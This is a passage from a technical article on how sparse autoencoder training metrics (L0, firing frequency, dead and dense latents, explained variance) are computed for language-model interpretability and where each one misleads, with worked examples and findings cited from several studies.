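# Metrics logged during sparse autoencoder training: how they are computed and what they miss

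## What a sparse autoencoder is trained to do and why training is judged by substitutes

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It takes in a vector of the larger model's internal numbers and rebuilds that vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction will represent something a person can recognise, such as a language, a topic or a grammatical pattern, which the raw numbers seldom do. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how neural networks compute their outputs. During training, users monitor a few metrics that are quick to compute, and use them to judge whether a run is going well and which of several runs to keep.

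### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, this vector has 2,304 entries. Researchers can record activations at several sites within a layer: the output of the attention block, which moves information between tokens; the output of the MLP, a block of ordinary neurons; or the residual stream, the running total that both blocks add to.

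Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so interpreting an activation vector one entry at a time, by looking for the text that makes each entry large, works poorly. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) starts from the usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model with *n*-dimensional activations represents far more than *n* concepts, each as a direction in the space. That many directions cannot all be at right angles, so they overlap, but this does little harm as long as only a few concepts are active on any one input.

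If that is right, an activation vector is roughly a sum of a few directions from a long fixed list, and an SAE is an attempt to recover that list. Rajamanoharan and colleagues argue that a faithful, sparse and readable decomposition would be useful even if some of the model's computation takes another form.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Let $x$ be an activation vector with $n$ entries, and let the SAE have $M$ hidden units, with $M$ much larger than $n$. The sample run in *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, from the manual for the open-source training library SAELens, uses 16,384 hidden units for vectors with 1,024 entries. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 16 million hidden units on activations from GPT-4.

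The encoder turns $x$ into $M$ non-negative numbers:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}\big)$$

The encoder first subtracts $b_{dec}$, a learned offset that centres the data. It then multiplies the result by the matrix $W_{enc}$, which gives one weighted sum for each hidden unit, and adds $b_{enc}$, which shifts each sum up or down. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so a unit whose shifted sum is negative is off for that token.

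The decoder rebuilds the vector from whatever is still on:

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec} f(x) + b_{dec} = b_{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the $i$-th column of $W_{dec}$, the direction that belongs to unit $i$. The full set of these columns is the dictionary.

A *latent* is a hidden unit of the SAE, with activation value $f_i(x)$ and direction $d_i$. A *feature* is a property or direction that the language model itself is thought to use. The literature often uses "feature" for both. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use it for the SAE's learned directions and note in a footnote that these need not be interpretable, and SAELens logs "dead features" where Gao's group would write "dead latents". The distinction matters when reading a training log because everything in the log describes latents or the vectors they reconstruct, which doesn't establish whether a given latent matches a feature.

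The standard training loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the L1 norm of the latents, which for non-negative numbers is just their sum, weighted by the coefficient $\lambda$. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) points out that without a sparsity term, an SAE could reconstruct its input without separating out anything meaningful. For example, an SAE with two latents for each coordinate of $x$, one for its positive part and one for its negative part, can copy every vector perfectly without explaining anything.

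Halving every latent's activation and doubling the length of every decoder direction halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction and the set of active latents unchanged. To prevent this, Rajamanoharan's group fix the length of each decoder direction at one. The training code in an earlier version of SAELens also multiplies each activation by the length of its decoder direction before summing the penalty, so rescaling can't lower the penalty even when the lengths are free to vary.

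### Four ways to enforce sparsity

The designer wants to keep the number of active latents small. Gradient descent cannot minimize this number directly, because a tiny change to a weight almost always leaves it unchanged and so provides no direction for the update. The main SAE designs differ in how they handle this problem.

The classic design pairs ReLU with the L1 penalty above, which pushes every activation towards zero and sets many to exactly zero. The penalty also makes the remaining activations too small, which is called shrinkage. For example, suppose $x$ has length 1 and lies exactly along one decoder direction, with $\lambda = 1$. An activation of $a$ gives a loss of $(1-a)^2 + a$, which is lowest at $a = 1/2$, so the SAE reconstructs only half the vector, although the same latent could reconstruct all of it.

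TopK drops the penalty. The encoder keeps the $k$ largest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero, and the loss is the squared error alone. The user picks $k$ directly instead of searching for a $\lambda$ that gives the right sparsity, but every token gets the same $k$, however simple or complicated it is.

BatchTopK fixes the average number of active latents per token over a training batch, so one token can use more latents than another. A trained SAE has to work on a single token without a batch, so SAELens saves a finished BatchTopK SAE in JumpReLU form.

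JumpReLU gives each latent a threshold and passes the latent's value through unchanged if it exceeds that threshold, or outputs zero otherwise. The thresholds are learned during training, with a penalty that approximates the number of active latents rather than the sum of their values.

SAELens now labels the L1 and TopK designs "legacy" and recommends BatchTopK or JumpReLU. The design affects how to interpret the logged number of active latents. In a TopK run this number is a setting, so a flat line doesn't show that training is going well. In an L1 or JumpReLU run it is a result of training and can go wrong. For example, if the number hasn't fallen by the end of training with the original JumpReLU penalty, the manual advises increasing `jumprelu_bandwidth` and perhaps raising the starting threshold.

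### Why the log holds substitutes

A low loss means that the SAE reconstructs activations well from few latents. Hardly anyone wants an SAE for its reconstructions, which are mostly a means of getting latents that correspond to things the language model uses and that people can understand. Gao and colleagues contrast this with language models, where the predictions are the product, so a lower prediction loss means a better product. Measuring the quality of an SAE's latents directly would require either a known set of correct features or a reader to interpret the latents.

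Nobody has a list of the features in Gemma or GPT-4 that could be used to check an SAE, as labelled photographs are used to check an image classifier. Shu and colleagues identify this absence of ground truth as the basic difficulty in evaluating SAEs.

The usual way to interpret a latent is to collect passages on which it fires and look for what they have in common, but this is too slow to do during training. At one minute per latent, the 16-million-latent SAE would take about 267,000 hours, or more than 130 working years, and the next training step would change the latents. Quick reading can also mislead. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "fires on *stop*" still earned a high score because it covered every real firing, and the scoring took little account of the many places where it wrongly predicted one. In 2024, checking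 for those false predictions with GPT-4 was too expensive to do routinely.

So training software logs proxy metrics, cheap numbers that stand in for the quality people want. Four are standard:

- L0 is the number of latents active on a token, averaged over many tokens.
- Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures.
- Loss recovered measures how well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations.
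- The dead-latent count is the number of latents that have not fired at all over some long stretch of tokens.

The first three measure whether the SAE is sparse and faithful, and the fourth measures whether part of the dictionary is going to waste. None of them involves looking at what a latent responds to. Rajamanoharan and colleagues' comparison of their new design, the Gated SAE, with the classic one illustrates this gap. The Gated SAE did clearly better on the proxy metrics, needing about half as many active latents for a similar quality of reconstruction. The group also had people rate latents from both designs in a small double-blind study, but could not establish that either design was more interpretable. A small study can easily miss a real difference, so the Gated SAE may still be more interpretable, but its clear gain on the proxies did not come with a clear gain in interpretability.

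### One training step and one evaluation

The sample run in the SAELens manual trains a sparse autoencoder on the activations of a one-layer language model that was trained on simple children's stories. The run lasts 30,000 steps of 4,096 tokens each, or about 123 million tokens.

To collect activations for a training step, the library runs the language model on text and records the vectors at the chosen site. The source code of the earlier SAELens version stops the language model right after the layer that contains the site, since later layers don't affect the recorded vectors. The library then shuffles vectors from many passages together in a buffer, so that a batch isn't one long run of neighbouring words. The trainer draws 4,096 vectors, encodes them and decodes them. It sums the squared error over the entries of each vector, averages over the batch and adds the sparsity penalty. It then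 computes gradients and updates the SAE's weights, leaving the language model's weights unchanged.

By the end of that step, the trainer has most of the data it needs for the log in memory. It has already computed the squared error as part of the loss. It gets L0 by counting the non-zero latents, and explained variance by comparing the inputs with their reconstructions. To track dead latents, it records when each latent last fired. One batch isn't enough to show that a latent is dead, since a working latent for something rare may well not fire for 4,096 tokens, but updating the record takes almost no compute.

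Measuring the SAE's effect on prediction requires further runs of the language model, because the run that collects activations stops before the model predicts anything. The software has to run the model all the way to its output on the same text, once unchanged and once with the SAE's reconstruction substituted at the site. Loss recovered requires a third run with the activations there removed, to show how poorly the model predicts without any information from the site. On a large model, these runs take substantial compute. Users can avoid running the language model during training steps by computing all the activations beforehand and storing them on disk, which SAELens supports, but the evaluation still needs the model.

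Full evaluations take more compute than the other metrics, so the trainer runs them less often. In the sample run, `wandb_log_frequency` is 30, so the trainer sends the lighter metrics to Weights & Biases, an online dashboard for training runs, every 30 steps. `eval_every_n_wandb_logs` is 20, so a full evaluation comes with every twentieth log, or once every 600 steps. Over the whole run, that makes about 1,000 points on the curves for L0 and explained variance and about 50 on the curve for prediction loss. Roughly 2.5 million training tokens pass between evaluations, and damage to the model's predictions can go unnoticed for that long.

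The evaluations also use little text. By default, the earlier version of SAELens evaluated the SAE every 1,000 steps on ten batches of 32 passages, each 128 tokens long. That is about 41,000 tokens, one hundredth of what the SAE had trained on since the previous evaluation. Small changes in the prediction curve may therefore be sampling noise.

Other libraries divide the work differently. SourcePulse's *dictionary_learning* entry describes a research library of that name that trains and evaluates SAEs, with a separate trainer for each design. *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*, from the research group EleutherAI, documents sparsify, a deliberately lean library that trains TopK SAEs and computes activations on the fly instead of storing them. (A transcoder is similar to an SAE but predicts a component's output from its input.) At version 1.3.0, evaluation of the SAE inside the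 language model was still on sparsify's to-do list, so anyone training with that version has to measure the effect on predictions separately.

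## Counting active latents: L0, firing frequency and dead latents

L0, firing frequency and the dead-latent count all come from the same table. It has one row per token and one column per latent, with a 1 wherever the latent fires (has an activation above zero) and a 0 everywhere else. Here is an invented example with four tokens and five latents:

| Token | A | B | C | D | E | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
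| The | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| old | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Paris | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| train | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Column mean** | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | |

Each row sum is the L0 of one token, and each column mean is the firing frequency of one latent. Latent E never fires, so on this sample it looks dead.

Write $A_{ti}$ for the entry at token $t$ and latent $i$, $N$ for the number of tokens, and $p_i$ for the firing frequency of latent $i$. Then

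$$\text{average } L_0 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\sum_{i} A_{ti} = \sum_{i} p_i$$

Average L0 is therefore the sum of all the firing frequencies. In the example, both come to 2.

*Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024) released SAEs with 24,576 latents each, and one of these SAEs had an L0 of about 50. L0 is the sum of the latents' firing frequencies, so the average latent in that SAE fires on 50/24,576 of tokens, or about 0.2%. A latent that fires on half of all tokens fires about 250 times as often as the average but adds only 0.5 to L0, and 10,000 latents that each fire once in 100,000 tokens together add only 0.1. L0 can therefore barely change while a few latents start firing on nearly every token or thousands stop firing, so it has to be read together with the individual frequencies.

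### L0 as a setting and as a result

In a TopK run, L0 is the chosen $k$. Gao and colleagues' code also sets negative values to zero, so L0 could drop below $k$, but they report that the $k$ largest values are almost always positive. A logged L0 of 32 therefore isn't evidence that tokens contain 32 features. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that a badly chosen L0 produces incorrect latents.

In an L1 run, L0 is an outcome of training, and it depends on more than the activations' content. Bloom used the same L1 coefficient at every layer of GPT-2 small, and L0 rose from 12 at the first layer to 71 at layer 9. Later layers may carry more features per token. Bloom also reports an explanation from Georg Lang, based on activation vectors getting longer in later layers. The squared error grows with the square of their length, while the L1 penalty grows only in proportion to it, so a fixed coefficient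 encourages sparsity less strongly in later layers. The two explanations can't be distinguished from the logged L0 alone.

BatchTopK, introduced in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024), keeps the $n \times k$ largest activations in a batch of $n$ tokens. This fixes the average L0 over the batch at exactly $k$ but lets it vary between tokens. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), which applies BatchTopK to a model that generates molecules, treats the batch average as something to check in a unit test, since a flat L0 line here does little more than confirm that the selection step is implemented correctly.

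After training, Bussmann and colleagues replace the batch-dependent cutoff with a fixed threshold $\theta$, which they compute by averaging the smallest surviving activation from each of several batches. A latent then fires whenever its activation exceeds $\theta$, regardless of what else is in the batch. During training, the cutoff rises when a batch strongly activates many latents, which keeps the average at $k$ latents per token. With a fixed threshold, the same text gets more than $k$ latents per token, and text that activates latents less strongly gets fewer. The average may stay close to $k$ on text similar to the training data, but it may not on a different mix, such as code or a second language.

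A higher L0 after conversion to a fixed threshold doesn't necessarily mean better reconstruction. Gao et al. trained SAEs with TopK, then replaced TopK with a fixed threshold. The threshold did as well as TopK when the resulting L0 was below the training $k$, but worse when it was above. SAELens saves BatchTopK SAEs in thresholded form, so the saved SAE's L0 can differ from the L0 in the training log. Anyone publishing the saved SAE should measure its L0 again, on the same text used to measure reconstruction error.

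### What the average leaves out

An SAE that uses 50 latents on every token has the same average L0 as one that uses 10 latents on nine tokens out of ten and 410 on the tenth. Bussmann's group plotted the number of active latents per input for a BatchTopK SAE, and some inputs activated a single latent while others activated more than 80. The inputs at the low end were mostly the marker that opens each text, which carries little information. Gao's group found that tokens later in a passage are harder to reconstruct and suggest that more features are present there. If so, average L0 also depends on passage length.

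The first token position can distort the average L0 in an L1 or JumpReLU run, where the number of active latents per token has no cap. In most layers of GPT-2 small, activation vectors at this position are more than ten times as long as elsewhere. If 5,000 latents fire there in each 128-token passage, that position alone adds about 39 to the average. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, exclude the special tokens that open, close and pad a text during training. Two L0 figures are comparable only if both include such tokens or both exclude them. Logging the median and a high percentile of the per-token counts, such as the 99th, would expose this kind of problem with almost no extra compute.

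### Reading a frequency histogram

Researchers usually plot the column means as a histogram of their base-10 logarithms, where −3 means one token in a thousand. Bloom calls this plot one of the most important things to get right when tuning an SAE, and says that in a good run most latents fall between about −5 or −4 and −3, with few above −2 and few in the spike of dead latents.

The average frequency of 0.2% in the earlier example has a base-10 logarithm of −2.7, which is above the range where Bloom wants most latents. Most latents can still be in that range, because a minority that fire often raise the average. In Gao's GPT-2 SAEs, the log frequencies were approximately normally distributed. If their standard deviation is 0.7, the mean frequency is about 3.7 times the median, so the median's logarithm is near −3.3.

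The left side of the plot depends partly on how frequency is measured. A dead latent has frequency zero, which has no logarithm, so the software adds a tiny constant first, and only that constant determines where the dead spike appears. The lowest nonzero frequency measurable with $N$ tokens is $1/N$. A default evaluation in the earlier SAELens used 41,000 tokens, which gives a limit of about −4.6 in log10 units. This is inside the healthy range, so many working latents would land in the dead spike. Gao's group counted firings over 15 million tokens.

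A second hump is worth investigating even when the dead spike is empty. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* found no dead latents, but more than half of the latents formed a cluster that fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all the latents in this cluster had the same encoder direction, so they were detecting the same thing, and the dead count doesn't measure that redundancy. On one input, 95% of them fired together. The same direction appeared in runs with other random seeds, which suggests that it belongs to the language model, but attempts to work out what it represented failed.

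### Dense latents

The dense latents are on the right of the histogram. They fire on more than 1% of tokens or, by a stricter definition, more than 10%, and they can make an SAE look better than it is. A latent that fires on half of all tokens adds only 0.5 to L0 but can track a direction along which the activations vary a great deal. Twenty such latents make up a fifth of an L0 of 50 but may account for far more than a fifth of the reconstruction. Bloom found dense latents hard to interpret but very helpful for reconstruction, and blames them for deceptively good statistics in earlier runs. Weakening the sparsity penalty leaves fewer latents dead but encourages dense ones, so tuning for a low dead count can produce more dense latents.

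Gao et al. describe an extreme case in which an SAE could learn the $k$ directions that explain the most variance and use them on every token, much as principal component analysis does. To check for this, they averaged the firing frequencies of the $n$ densest latents, where $n$ is the dimension of the activation vector (768 in GPT-2 small). Dense solutions began to appear around $k = 256$ and were clear at $k = 512$, where the latents also seemed noticeably less interpretable.

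Some dense latents do represent something. Gao et al. examined the most frequently active latents in several GPT-2 SAEs and found the same ones recurring. One, active on about 40% of tokens, activated more strongly later in the passage, and another activated more strongly towards the start. A third, active on about 20% of tokens, responded most to repetitive sequences such as lists of dates.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense latents (those active on more than 10% of tokens) are a by-product of training. They took an SAE trained on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations. A new SAE trained on what was left learned almost no dense latents. As a control, they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, and dense latents appeared as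 before. The result was the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

This shows that dense latents come from something in the activations, but not that the language model uses it, since an SAE trained to reconstruct will also encode variation that has no effect on the output. Sun and colleagues have more direct evidence of use for some groups of dense latents. Certain dense latents lie in directions that barely affect which token the model predicts, and removing one pair of them lowered the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of their uncertainty. Others raise or lower the odds of many tokens with the same first letter. One latent for R is active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R.

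Dense latents often come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions, and two groups explain this differently. Gao's group found that the less active member always seemed uninterpretable and guessed that it cancels stray activations of the other, which would make it a failure of optimisation. Sun's group thinks each pair represents a single line, with one latent for each direction because activations can't be negative. When they steered Gemma towards one member or the other of several pairs, the generated text often moved to the topic that the chosen latent had been tracking in that passage. Sun's explanation fits those pairs better, but neither group tested every pair. It therefore makes sense to count dense latents separately and inspect them before deciding that a run has failed.

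### When a latent counts as dead

A latent is dead if it never fires, but nobody can check every possible text, so each definition sets a limit on how long to wait. The limits differ widely:

- Gao's and Wang's groups wait 10 million tokens.
- Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, wait 256,000 examples during training and use 100,000 held-out examples for the finished SAE.
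- *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic data, uses a million samples.
- *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) counts in training steps, 100 for GPT-2 and 1,000 for Mistral, so the number of tokens depends on the batch size.
- *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection* (2026) gives a formula that checks a single batch.
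- *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), on SAEs for medical text search, goes through the whole training corpus and all the training queries. This leaves no sampling error for that collection, though a latent that is silent there may still fire on other text.

A short wait mislabels working latents. If a latent fires on a share $p$ of tokens, and the tokens are independent, the chance that it stays silent for $N$ tokens is

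$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

For a latent that fires once in 10,000 tokens and a window of two 4,096-token batches, this is $0.9999^{8192}$, or 44%. A count over two batches would call almost half of all such latents dead. Rarer latents need much longer windows. The table gives the chance that a working latent looks dead:

| Window | Tokens or examples | Fires once in 100,000 | Fires once in 1,000,000 |
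|---|---|---|---|
| Two batches | 8,192 | 92% | 99% |
| Simon and colleagues, finished SAE | 100,000 | 37% | 90% |
| Simon and colleagues, during training | 256,000 | 8% | 77% |
| *SynthSAEBench* | 1,000,000 | under 0.01% | 37% |
| Gao and colleagues; Wang and colleagues | 10,000,000 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

To keep the error below 5%, $N$ must be at least $3/p$, so the right window depends on how often the dictionary's latents fire. Simon's group found that their dead counts stopped changing by about 100,000 examples. Their standard SAE has 8,192 latents and an L0 of 64, so the average latent fires about once in 128 tokens. In a dictionary of 16 million latents with an L0 of 128, the average latent would fire about once in 125,000 tokens and would be counted as dead nearly half the time with a window of 100,000.

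The formula is also too optimistic for ordinary text, where neighbouring tokens share a topic. Suppose a latent fires in only one of every 3,906 passages, on 50 of that passage's 128 tokens, giving it a frequency of one in 10,000. Because its firings are clustered, an evaluation on 320 passages (about 41,000 tokens) would miss it 92% of the time, compared with less than 2% if they were independent.

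Some users prefer a frequency threshold and treat any latent with a firing frequency below, say, one in 10,000 as dead. Such a threshold would have caught the cluster of near-identical latents described above, which a test for complete silence missed. It would also discard latents for things that are rare. But rare firing can also be a bad sign. In *SynthSAEBench*, many latents in the BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 15 counted as dead but still fired occasionally, far too rarely for the window to catch. *SynthSAEBench* suggests that these SAEs had settled into poor solutions.

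The window also delays when dead latents can first appear in the log. With a limit of 10 million tokens and batches of 4,096, the dead-latent curve stays at zero for the first 2,441 steps, however badly the run begins.

### Three ways to revive dead latents

A dead latent contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so its weights get no gradient from the main loss and it can't improve by itself. To help prevent this, SAELens recommends raising the L1 penalty gradually, and Gao's group start each encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction. Bloom found that raising the learning rate gradually kept more latents alive. There are three main remedies for latents that die anyway.

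*Resampling* overwrites dead latents. The pseudocode in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) draws one random input for each dead latent and computes the part of that input that the SAE fails to reconstruct. It scales this error to length one and uses it as the latent's new decoder direction, so the latent now points at something the SAE was missing. It also sets the encoder weights to a tenth of the scaled error and the bias to zero. Resampling can disrupt training. Bloom describes the loss spiking after each round and taking a long time to settle, which was a little like restarting training. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* limits the disruption by resampling at most 2% of latents in each round.

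*Ghost gradients*, which Anthropic's interpretability team described in January 2024, add a loss term that continuously trains dead latents to reconstruct the current error. For this term only, the code replaces each dead latent's ReLU with an exponential. The exponential is positive and has a nonzero slope even for negative inputs, so a latent whose pre-activation is far below zero still receives a gradient.

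*AuxK*, the auxiliary loss from Gao's group, follows a similar idea in TopK SAEs. Let $e = x - \hat{x}$ be the error of the main reconstruction. Among the dead latents, the code takes the $k_{aux}$ with the highest values before the cutoff (typically 512), uses them alone to build a reconstruction $\hat{e}$ of the error, and adds

$$\alpha \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert_2^2$$

to the loss, with $\alpha$ typically 1/32. This raises the computing cost by about 10%. Without any countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died in the group's tests. With AuxK and the parallel starting directions, 7% were dead in the 16-million-latent SAE, which is still more than a million latents. Later work has seen similar drops. In *Explanations that Transfer*, AuxK cut the dead latents in an SAE of 9,216 from 2,713 to 38 on average. The margin of error over three runs was ±116, so a single run could easily leave over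 a hundred.

If an AuxK implementation applies ReLU to the dead latents first, those with negative values become zero and get no gradient, a problem ghost gradients were designed to avoid. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) replaces this ReLU with a leaky version, which lets a little of each negative value through. In a small synthetic test, latents that had received no gradient then received one, but the test didn't address whether they went on to learn anything useful.

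### The ghost-gradient bug

Bloom's 2024 release shows how the dead count can mislead a careful user. Earlier SAEs in the project had about 50,000 latents and trained on a billion tokens in around 20 hours, with three rounds of resampling. Bloom then added ghost gradients, halved the dictionary to about 25,000 latents and cut the data to 300 million tokens. Training took three hours, and Bloom reported 100% of latents alive from layer 6 onwards. Bloom gave ghost gradients much of the credit, although the dictionary size and the amount of data had also changed.

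Within a day, a reader found an error in the code. It took the exponential of each dead latent's value after ReLU instead of before. In an SAE with ReLU, a latent is dead because its value before ReLU is negative on every token. ReLU turns these values into zero, and the exponential of zero is one, so every dead latent had a constant output of one. Its encoder therefore received no gradient, and the remedy could not revive it.

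Bloom ran further tests and concluded that later layers had few dead latents simply because the dictionary was smaller. The SAEs were still quite good, and a corrected version of ghost gradients reduced the dead count further.

Wang's group has measurements that show how large the effect of dictionary size can be. They trained TopK SAEs of three sizes on the residual stream at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, with an L0 of 32 and the same recipe each time:

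| Latents | Dead | Living latents (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 27% | 12,000 |
| 32,768 | 46% | 17,800 |
| 65,536 | 61% | 25,300 |

Halving the dictionary from 32,768 latents lowers the share of dead latents from 46% to 27% without any remedy. It also leaves fewer live latents, so a lower dead percentage doesn't mean that more latents are in use. L0 matters just as much, since fewer than 1% of latents were dead at all three dictionary sizes when L0 was 128. To test a remedy, a user has to compare runs with and without it at the same dictionary size and L0. It also helps to record how many of the latents the software flags as dead fire again later, because that number would probably have been low with Bloom's bug.

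### Why latents die

The share of dead latents depends on the model and layer as well as on dictionary size and L0. Simon's group trained SAEs with identical settings on many kinds of model and found almost no dead latents on GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structure. In ESM3, a protein language model, 20% to 80% of latents were dead, depending on the layer.

They trace the difference to the average activation vector, $\mu$. Before training, when the biases are zero, the value of latent $i$ with encoder weights $w_i$ splits into two parts:

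$$w_i \cdot x = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (x - \mu)$$

The first part is the same for every input, and only the second depends on content. Suppose one entry of $x$ is always about 1,000 while the others vary around zero by about 1. Before the first training step, a latent whose random initial weight on that entry is +0.01 already gets a constant +10 and fires on every input, while one whose weight is −0.01 gets −10 and never fires.

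Simon and colleagues measure the problem by $\gamma = \lVert\mu\rVert / \lVert\sigma\rVert$, the length of the average vector divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. If values follow a normal distribution, the share of latents that stay below zero on all $N$ test examples is

$$\Phi(-C/\gamma)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $C$ is about 4.26 for $N$ = 100,000. At $\gamma = 1$, practically no latents are dead. At $\gamma = 15$, roughly the figure for AlphaFold3, the share is 39%. A longer window hardly helps, since with 10 million examples it would still be 36%. These latents really are stuck, unlike the merely rare ones that a short window mislabels.

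With TopK, a latent can also be dead despite having a positive value, because the few latents that line up best with $\mu$ fill the top $k$ places on every input. For $k = 64$ and 8,192 latents, the group's formula for this case predicts that 98% start out dead at $\gamma = 15$, which matches what they saw on AlphaFold3. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the share of latents dead at the start was 0.82 for latents stuck below zero and 0.89 for the TopK case.

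The two kinds of dead latents recover at very different speeds during training. In synthetic data with $\gamma = 20$, latents that had lost the TopK competition came back within about 200,000 steps, as the winners shrank. Latents stuck below zero could return only as the SAE's bias learned to subtract $\mu$, which was still incomplete after 2 million steps. With the bias frozen, they never recovered. Live latents learn $\mu$ faster than the bias does, which leaves less error to move the bias. This may also explain why Bloom got fewer dense latents after starting the decoder bias at the geometric median of the activations, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. The bias then already covers the constant part, so no latent has to stay active to supply it.

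The same experiments explain why AuxK helps some SAEs and not others. AuxK stopped more latents from dropping below zero while the winners shrank. It didn't speed up the bias, and it sends no gradient to latents already below zero. Without AuxK, so many latents died as others revived that the number of dead latents could stay almost flat, so a flat dead-latent curve can hide heavy turnover.

Starting the bias at the centre of the activations removes this cause of dead latents. This cut the share of latents dead at the start of training from 83% to nearly zero on ESM3, and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. It failed on one model in the set, the genomic model Evo1, where 58% of latents were still dead after training. Four of the 4,096 principal components of Evo1's activations hold 99% of the variance, so latents that point in other directions rarely activate. Rescaling the activations to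 have equal variance in every direction eliminated the remaining dead latents.

Wang's group had earlier found a milder form of this in language models. By their measure, the outputs of attention blocks occupy only about 60% of the available dimensions, against about 90% for the residual stream, and SAEs trained on attention outputs have many more dead latents. They regard this as a correlation and consider its cause unsettled, though the Evo1 result is evidence that low dimensionality causes dead latents in the extreme case. Their remedy, Active Subspace Initialization, initializes all latents within the subspace that the activations occupy.

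### Whether revived latents are worth having

The dead count treats every latent that fires as a success. Wang and colleagues compared it with reconstruction error on attention outputs from Llama-3.1-8B, using dictionaries of 32,768 latents and an L0 of 50. The error here is a normalised squared error, so lower is better:

| Layer | Method | Dead latents | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Plain TopK | 16,144 | 0.334 |
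| 15 | AuxK | 55 | 0.322 |
| 15 | Active Subspace Initialization | 4 | 0.317 |
| 7 | Plain TopK | 25,836 | 0.329 |
| 7 | AuxK | 98 | 0.298 |
| 7 | Active Subspace Initialization | 5,308 | 0.289 |

At layer 15, AuxK revived about 16,000 latents, almost doubling the number in use, and the error fell by about 3%. At layer 7, the SAE with 5,308 dead latents reconstructed better than the one with 98, so a user who picked the run with fewer dead latents would have picked the worse of the two remedies. The same happened in dictionaries of up to a million latents, and Wang's group concludes that the latents AuxK revives add little to reconstruction.

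These figures don't measure whether the extra latents are interpretable. Wang's group rated 50 latents from a plain TopK SAE and 50 from one with their initialisation, without knowing which SAE each latent came from. They found a clear pattern, with at most one or two exceptions, in 30 latents from the plain SAE and 31 from the other. The sample is small, but it gives no sign that the extra live latents were worse. The group did not rate latents revived by AuxK.

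Simon's group checked latents against known biology by counting how many of 187 protein concepts had at least one ESM3 latent that detected them well. An SAE with 8,192 latents and no centring captured 73 concepts. With centring, an SAE with only 2,048 latents captured 100, so in this case preventing latents from dying did produce better ones. Normalising each activation vector separately, another common preprocessing step, also cut the share of dead latents on ESM3, from about 75% to about 20%, but the resulting SAE captured fewer concepts than the one trained with neither step.

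## Computing explained variance

L0 and the dead-latent count describe which latents fire. Explained variance measures how well the active latents reconstruct the activation vector by comparing the squared reconstruction error with the variance of the activations. The squared error alone is hard to interpret because activation vectors are longer in some layers and models than in others, as *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* shows for GPT-2 small, LLaMA-2 and Gemma. A squared error of 50 could mean an excellent reconstruction at one layer and a useless one at another. Dividing by the variance removes this dependence on scale, but people do the division in several ways, and the results can differ by more than 20 percentage points.

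### Total error over total variance

Let $x_t$ be the activation vector at token $t$, $\hat{x}_t$ its reconstruction, and $\mu$ the mean of the activation vectors over all $N$ tokens. Write $e_t = \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert^2$ for the squared error at a token and $s_t = \lVert x_t - \mu \rVert^2$ for that token's squared distance from the mean. The usual definition is

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t e_t}{\sum_t s_t}$$

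The denominator is the error of a trivial model that outputs $\mu$ for every token. An SAE with the same error scores 0, one with a larger error scores below 0, and one that reconstructs perfectly scores 1. The fraction alone is called the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026) uses the same formula under its statistical name, $R^2$.

Suppose four tokens have the two-dimensional activations (40, 0), (20, 0), (30, 1) and (30, −1). Their mean is (30, 0), so their squared distances from it are 100, 100, 1 and 1. Say each reconstruction's first coordinate is too small, by $\sqrt{5}$ for the first two tokens and $\sqrt{0.5}$ for the others. The squared errors are then 5, 5, 0.5 and 0.5. The total error is 11 and the total variance is 202, so the explained variance is 1 − 11/202, or 94.6%.

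This score mostly describes the two tokens far from the mean, as a rearrangement of the FVU makes clear:

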